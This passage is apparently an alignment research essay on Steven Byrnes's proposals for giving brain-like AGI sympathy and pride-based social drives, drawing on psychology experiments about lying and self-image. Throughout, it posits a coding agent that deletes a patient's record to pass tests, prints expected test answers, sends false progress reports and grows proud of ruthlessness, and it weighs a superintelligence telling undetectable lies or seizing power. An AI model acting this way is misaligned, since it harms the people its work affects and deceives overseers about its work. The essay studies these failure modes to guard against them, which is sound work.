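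No experiment has confirmed this account, and Byrnes says that, as far as he knows, scientists have not yet discovered the neurons he has in mind. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have acted as reward and punishment since early in human history, which fits Approval Reward. But Heyes disputes the wider view that people inherit mechanisms specialized for dealing with rules in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*.

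Beren Millidge has argued that empathy doesn't need a dedicated drive, because it follows from a learned model of reward. If he is right, a brain-like AGI might develop some sympathy without a drive built for it. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. On his view, an agent might at first dislike someone else's pain because it resembles its own, but it would soon learn that the other person's pain doesn't hurt it.

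### Reward from a thought

The coding agent never sees the patient, so its sympathy can matter only if merely thinking about the patient triggers reward. Byrnes uses spiders to explain how this could work. The genome can build a detector for a large spider in view, but it can't build one for every reason to believe a spider is hiding nearby. Suppose only the sight of a spider triggers punishment. The thought of a hidden spider will also seem bad at first, because it resembles the sight of one. But the learner will soon discover that closing its eyes ends the punishment, and it will stop worrying about spiders it can't see.

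Byrnes's solution is that some generalization happens inside the reward function, before it produces the reward signal. A second learned system learns what usually accompanies the sight of a spider, and it triggers actual punishment when it detects similar signs in the brain's thoughts. The value function keeps predicting punishment for hidden spiders because the punishment does occur. According to *Reward Function Design* (2025), this can make a reward depend on what the agent thinks as well as what it does, whereas behaviorist rewards never depend on the agent's thoughts.

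On this account, people have innate detectors for faces, voices and touch, which train a model to recognize when they are thinking about a person. The model learns only while somebody is physically present, but it still responds to thoughts when nobody is there. If it also learned at those times, every thought about an absent friend would count as a false alarm, because no face or voice came with it, and sympathy for absent people would fade.

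Pausing the updates can preserve mistakes too. Someone with a phobia may stay afraid of harmless garden spiders after thousands of encounters, because the thought of a spider triggers the reaction that seems to justify the fear. Likewise, if an agent had wrongly learned to see some group of people as objects, it would have little chance of correcting the mistake while working alone.

### Harm that stays unpleasant

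*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* illustrates the effect with an all-powerful being, Omega, who offers Byrnes a button each day. Pressing it would hurt aliens too far away for him ever to meet, and nobody would ever know whether he did. On the first day, the button would put an annoying speck of dust in one alien's eye and save 100,000 people from catching HIV, so he presses it. The deals then get worse. By the tenth day, the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea, and he refuses to press it.

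Byrnes expects an AGI with behaviorist rewards to give in to a similar series of temptations, but he holds out himself because the thought of the aliens hurts him as directly as stubbing his toe. Under the update rule, the first press brings more pleasure than displeasure and may make the next one more tempting. Eventually, though, his displeasure at the thought of the victims outweighs the pleasure of the gift, the prediction error turns negative, and he stops pressing.

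Some commenters thought this was too flattering to people. One expected at least 1 to 5% of people to keep pressing the button, and attributed good behavior more to the police and our dependence on one another. Another pointed out that for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, even while living alongside slaves, and that few people today object to eating meat. Byrnes largely agreed with the first. He uses human kindness to show that such motives are possible and makes no claim about how common they are.

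In the booking example, how much sympathy would help depends on the size of the reward for deleting the patient's record. Suppose the reward function subtracts 2 when the agent believes it has harmed someone. The deletion earns 1 because the tests pass, so the total reward is −1. The agent predicted −1, because it started with a weight of −1 on harm. With no prediction error, it learns nothing from the misdeed and is as reluctant as before to delete an employee's record from the payroll program. If the deletion earned 3, however, the total would be 1, and the weights would change just as they did in the agent without sympathy.

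| Payment for the misdeed | Sympathy cost | Total reward | First prediction error | Value of the same misdeed in a new task after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | +1/3 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1/3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | +1/3 |

The agent's aversion to harm starts to weaken before the misdeed becomes profitable. With a payment of 2, the agent only breaks even, but it had expected to lose 1, so its weight on harm still rises from −1 to −2/3.

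Even after a payment of 3, sympathy helps to correct the spillover. Suppose the agent deletes the employee's record and this pays only 1. It expected +1/3 and receives −1, and with a learning rate of 0.1, that single disappointment pushes its estimate just below zero. An agent without sympathy would receive 1, which is more than it expected, and would like the deletion better than before. The correction comes too late for the first employee, though. (Fixing the learned weight on harm would not provide this correction, because it leaves the reward itself unchanged.)

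Sympathy doesn't discourage misbehavior when the agent believes that nobody gets hurt. An agent that prints the expected answers on a coding test gets no negative reward from sympathy, so it can still come to value other cheats that seem harmless, and it can still learn that undetected violations are rewarded.

The agent can also avoid the sympathy penalty without helping anyone. Byrnes says people do this by not thinking about the sufferer, not quite seeing them as a person, seeing them as an enemy or as unimportant, or persuading themselves that the sufferer is fine. The coding agent could think of the patient as a row in a table. If this removed the penalty, the total reward for a deletion would be 1 instead of −1, and the agent would learn to think of people as rows. That habit could do a lot of damage in other tasks, because it would weaken the agent's reluctance to harm anybody it knew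 only through data.

Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend than that they sometimes don't. He attributes this attention partly to Approval Reward, because people enjoy imagining themselves as obviously compassionate. He also doubts that sympathy would be safe without Approval Reward, because an agent that wanted only to maximize people's pleasure might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin.

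### Whether pride needs a chance of being caught

Approval Reward can also come from a thought. If your friends like baggy jeans, you can enjoy their approval by imagining them seeing you in a pair. Imagined approval is much weaker than the real thing, but it is immediate and takes no effort, and *Social drives 2* (2025) guesses that some people turn to it 10,000 times a day. Byrnes identifies this feeling with pride, and thinks it gradually shapes the self-image. For example, if someone likes both reading in bed and walking alone, but his friends admire walkers and find readers embarrassing, he will come to see walking as what he really wants and reading as a bad habit, and he will use willpower to walk more.

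A proud agent might refuse to cheat even when it couldn't get caught. Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether it would, and *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents the question as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. The pessimist says this deters him only because getting caught is at least conceivable. The pessimist argues that a superintelligence could find lies nobody would ever discover, and then nothing would hold it back. It could also brainwash people into adoring it if it wanted admiration.

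The optimist replies that people care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, neither of whom can catch them or be brainwashed. Byrnes also worries about getting caught in lies that the other person wouldn't mind, yet he is hardly bothered by annoying people when he disagrees with them publicly and is sure he is right. So he seems to care mostly about living up to his idea of himself as honest and correct. A commenter suggested a better reply for the pessimist, that someone who is sure he is right may also expect others to agree with him eventually.

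The pessimist then argues that pride needs occasional contact with real approval and real shame, since people start behaving badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive extreme differences in power but don't arise automatically.

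Experiments on lying give the optimist some support. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 experiments in which more than 44,000 people privately observed a random outcome, such as a die roll, and reported it for money. People gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, although the experimenters usually couldn't tell whether any individual had lied. But most of the sums were small, and the researchers concluded that people want to appear honest as well as be honest. Someone who reports the highest number may look suspicious even if nobody saw the die.

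Another commenter proposed making an AI risk-averse instead, so that, whatever its other goals, it would prefer a small certain payment to a gamble on seizing power. Byrnes answered that an AI able to act freely in the world could take what it wanted without much risk.

### Which virtues an agent would be proud of

People can take pride in almost anything their friends admire, including ruthlessness. Byrnes describes two ways Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. In the "person-first" route, Bob's friends and favorite celebrities admire connoisseurs, so he becomes one. In the "desire-first" route, Bob loves wine, so he comes to like and admire other wine enthusiasts and feels proud of being like them.

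The person-first route looks risky for the coding agent. Its developers would presumably show approval when the tests passed, even if the agent had cheated without their noticing, so approval would always come with pleased developers but only sometimes with honest work. Byrnes also expects an AGI to learn "coming across as honest" more easily than "honesty", because how it comes across affects people's immediate reactions. The agent would then want admiration and readily lie to get it.

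Byrnes prefers the desire-first route. He traces his own scrupulous honesty to an innate dislike of feeling confused, which he thinks grew into pride in understanding things and explaining them truthfully. An AGI with a similar dislike might be ashamed to print the expected answers, because doing so would leave the bug unexplained. Byrnes is still unsure how such a desire turns into pride, and his main evidence is his own temperament. A person can hate being confused and still enjoy confusing other people. He also concedes that the scheme looks convoluted and might fail under new technology or extreme differences in power.

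### How a self-image could bring character change back

A brain-like AGI would have no imitated characters for reward to select, so a change in its character would need another cause. Approval Reward could be that cause, because the agent would find some ideas of itself pleasant and others painful.

Suppose the agent admires its developers and then remembers the patient's record. Imagining how they would see what it did is painful. It could restore the record and own up, avoid thinking about it, or imagine other people's approval instead. It has read about plenty of people who would admire someone for getting results and not fussing over rules, and picturing their admiration would feel better than picturing the developers' disappointment. The relief would reinforce the new self-image. The agent might eventually be proud of its ruthlessness and find ruthless plans attractive even when they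 gained it nothing.

This goes beyond Byrnes's examples but uses only the mechanisms he proposes. He also says that at least some sociopaths seem to lack a strong, anchoring sense of self, which he attributes to weak or absent Approval Reward. If that is right, Approval Reward could make an agent honest in private, but it would also give the agent a character that could be corrupted.

Byrnes thinks that developers, unlike parents of teenagers, could choose whose approval matters to an AGI. They would use software that recognizes particular people on video. This would make it harder for the agent to replace its developers with more indulgent admirers, though it might still persuade itself that the developers would secretly be impressed.

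### What people do after their own misdeeds

Psychologists have studied whether people revise their self-image to fit their behavior. In *Self-Perception Theory* (1972), Daryl Bem proposed that people learn about their own attitudes partly as an outsider would, by observing what they do, especially when their inner feelings are weak or ambiguous. He used this to explain a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, in which students did an hour of dull tasks and then told the next participant that the tasks were fun. Students paid $1 to say this later rated the tasks 1.35 on average, on a scale from −5 to 5, while those paid $20 rated them −0.05. On Bem's account, the students paid $1 inferred that they must have meant what they said, because the payment was too small to explain why they said it.

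For the coding agent, this reverses the table's conclusion. Large rewards change the weights most, but they should change the agent's self-image little because they also give it an excuse. An agent that harmed people for a tiny reward would have more reason to conclude that it was the sort of agent that harms people.

The evidence for these theories has not held up well. Vaidis and colleagues (2024) tested a related procedure in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants, who wrote essays, some against their own views. The theories predict that writing such an essay changes people's attitudes more when they feel free to refuse, since they then can't blame the experimenter, but feeling free to refuse made no significant difference. People who argued against their own views did end up closer to the opposite view than people who wrote a neutral essay, but their own arguments may have persuaded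 them.

A 1966 experiment by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser comes closer to spillover. They asked householders in California to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawns. Only 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those first asked to display a small sign about safe driving and nearly half of those first asked to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful. The petition had nothing to do with driving, so these people may have come to see themselves as supporters of good causes. But later meta-analyses found much smaller effects on average, and the experiment concerned good deeds rather than misbehavior.

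Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008) proposed in *The Dishonesty of Honest People* that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. Students searched 20 grids for pairs of numbers that added up to ten. They solved 3.1 grids on average when someone checked their work, and claimed 4.2 out of a possible 20 when they could throw the worksheet away and report their own score. In another experiment, students claimed 6.2 when paid in cash, but 9.4 when paid in tokens that they exchanged for cash moments later, apparently because taking tokens felt less like stealing. A coding agent that thought of its cheat as a "workaround" might similarly cheat more while still thinking of itself as honest.

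In their best-known result, students who had first tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed about 1.45 fewer grids than students who had recalled books they had read at school. Verschuere and colleagues (2018) coordinated a replication in 25 laboratories. In their main analysis, which covered 19 laboratories and 4,674 people, those given this moral reminder claimed 0.11 more grids, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The replication removes the evidence that the reminder works, but it doesn't refute the idea that self-image limits cheating. That idea also fits the restraint people show when they report private die rolls.

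Contrary to self-perception theory, research on moral licensing suggests that people who have just done something good feel entitled to behave worse, while people who feel guilty try to make up for it. In a 2009 study, Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin had 46 students write a story about themselves using flattering, neutral or unflattering words, then asked them to donate to charity. Students given flattering words donated $1.07 on average, compared with $2.71 for neutral words and $5.30 for unflattering ones. If an AGI worked this way, its rewarded misdeeds might make it behave better for a while, and a long record of honest work might make it feel free to cheat.

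The evidence for licensing is also weak. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation. But their own three attempts to replicate results from the 2009 study, all with larger samples, had failed. Kuper and Bott (2019) then corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Their two methods gave estimates of 0.18 and −0.05 standard deviations, and the second means no licensing. A more recent meta-analysis by Rotella and colleagues found that licensing was stronger when other people were watching, which suggests it has more to do with reputation than with self-image.

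This evidence suggests that one misdeed does little to change an adult's character, for better or worse. That is only mildly reassuring about an AGI, because the experiments mostly measured behavior within minutes of a single act, in people who already knew a good deal about themselves. Bem's theory predicts larger effects in an agent that knows little about itself except that it cheated and was rewarded.

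### Whether the drives would last

Byrnes describes two dilemmas for any plan of this kind. The first concerns the reactions that make an agent feel sympathy or pride. If the agent keeps updating these reactions from new experience, it will eventually reach situations, such as those created by new technology, where whatever triggers them no longer matches what its designers intended. If it stops, its understanding of the world will keep changing until the old reactions no longer mean what they once did. For example, an agent that learned to care about people before it knew about digital copies of them might react to the copies almost at random.

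The second dilemma is whether developers should lock in values such as "torture is bad". Doing so rules out moral growth in that area and makes the agent brittle, but if they lock in nothing, they can't predict what the agent will want later. One commenter suggested that the agent could predict where changes to itself would lead and refuse those that would end in torture. To do that, the agent would already need fairly good values when it made the prediction.

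Byrnes used to think that pausing updates was a large part of what makes people kind. He now thinks he overstated this, because pausing by itself produces things like phobias. In the Omega case, he thinks the important factor is that the reward depends on whether he believes the aliens are happy. For both dilemmas, he leans toward letting the agent keep updating instead of locking in its values, since people already live this way. He hopes the agent would use foresight to protect the values it cares about most.

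If the social drives kept updating, rewarded misbehavior could change them. For example, if users were visibly pleased by the coding agent's false progress reports, the agent would learn that such reports make people happy, and it could feel both sympathy and pride while misleading them.
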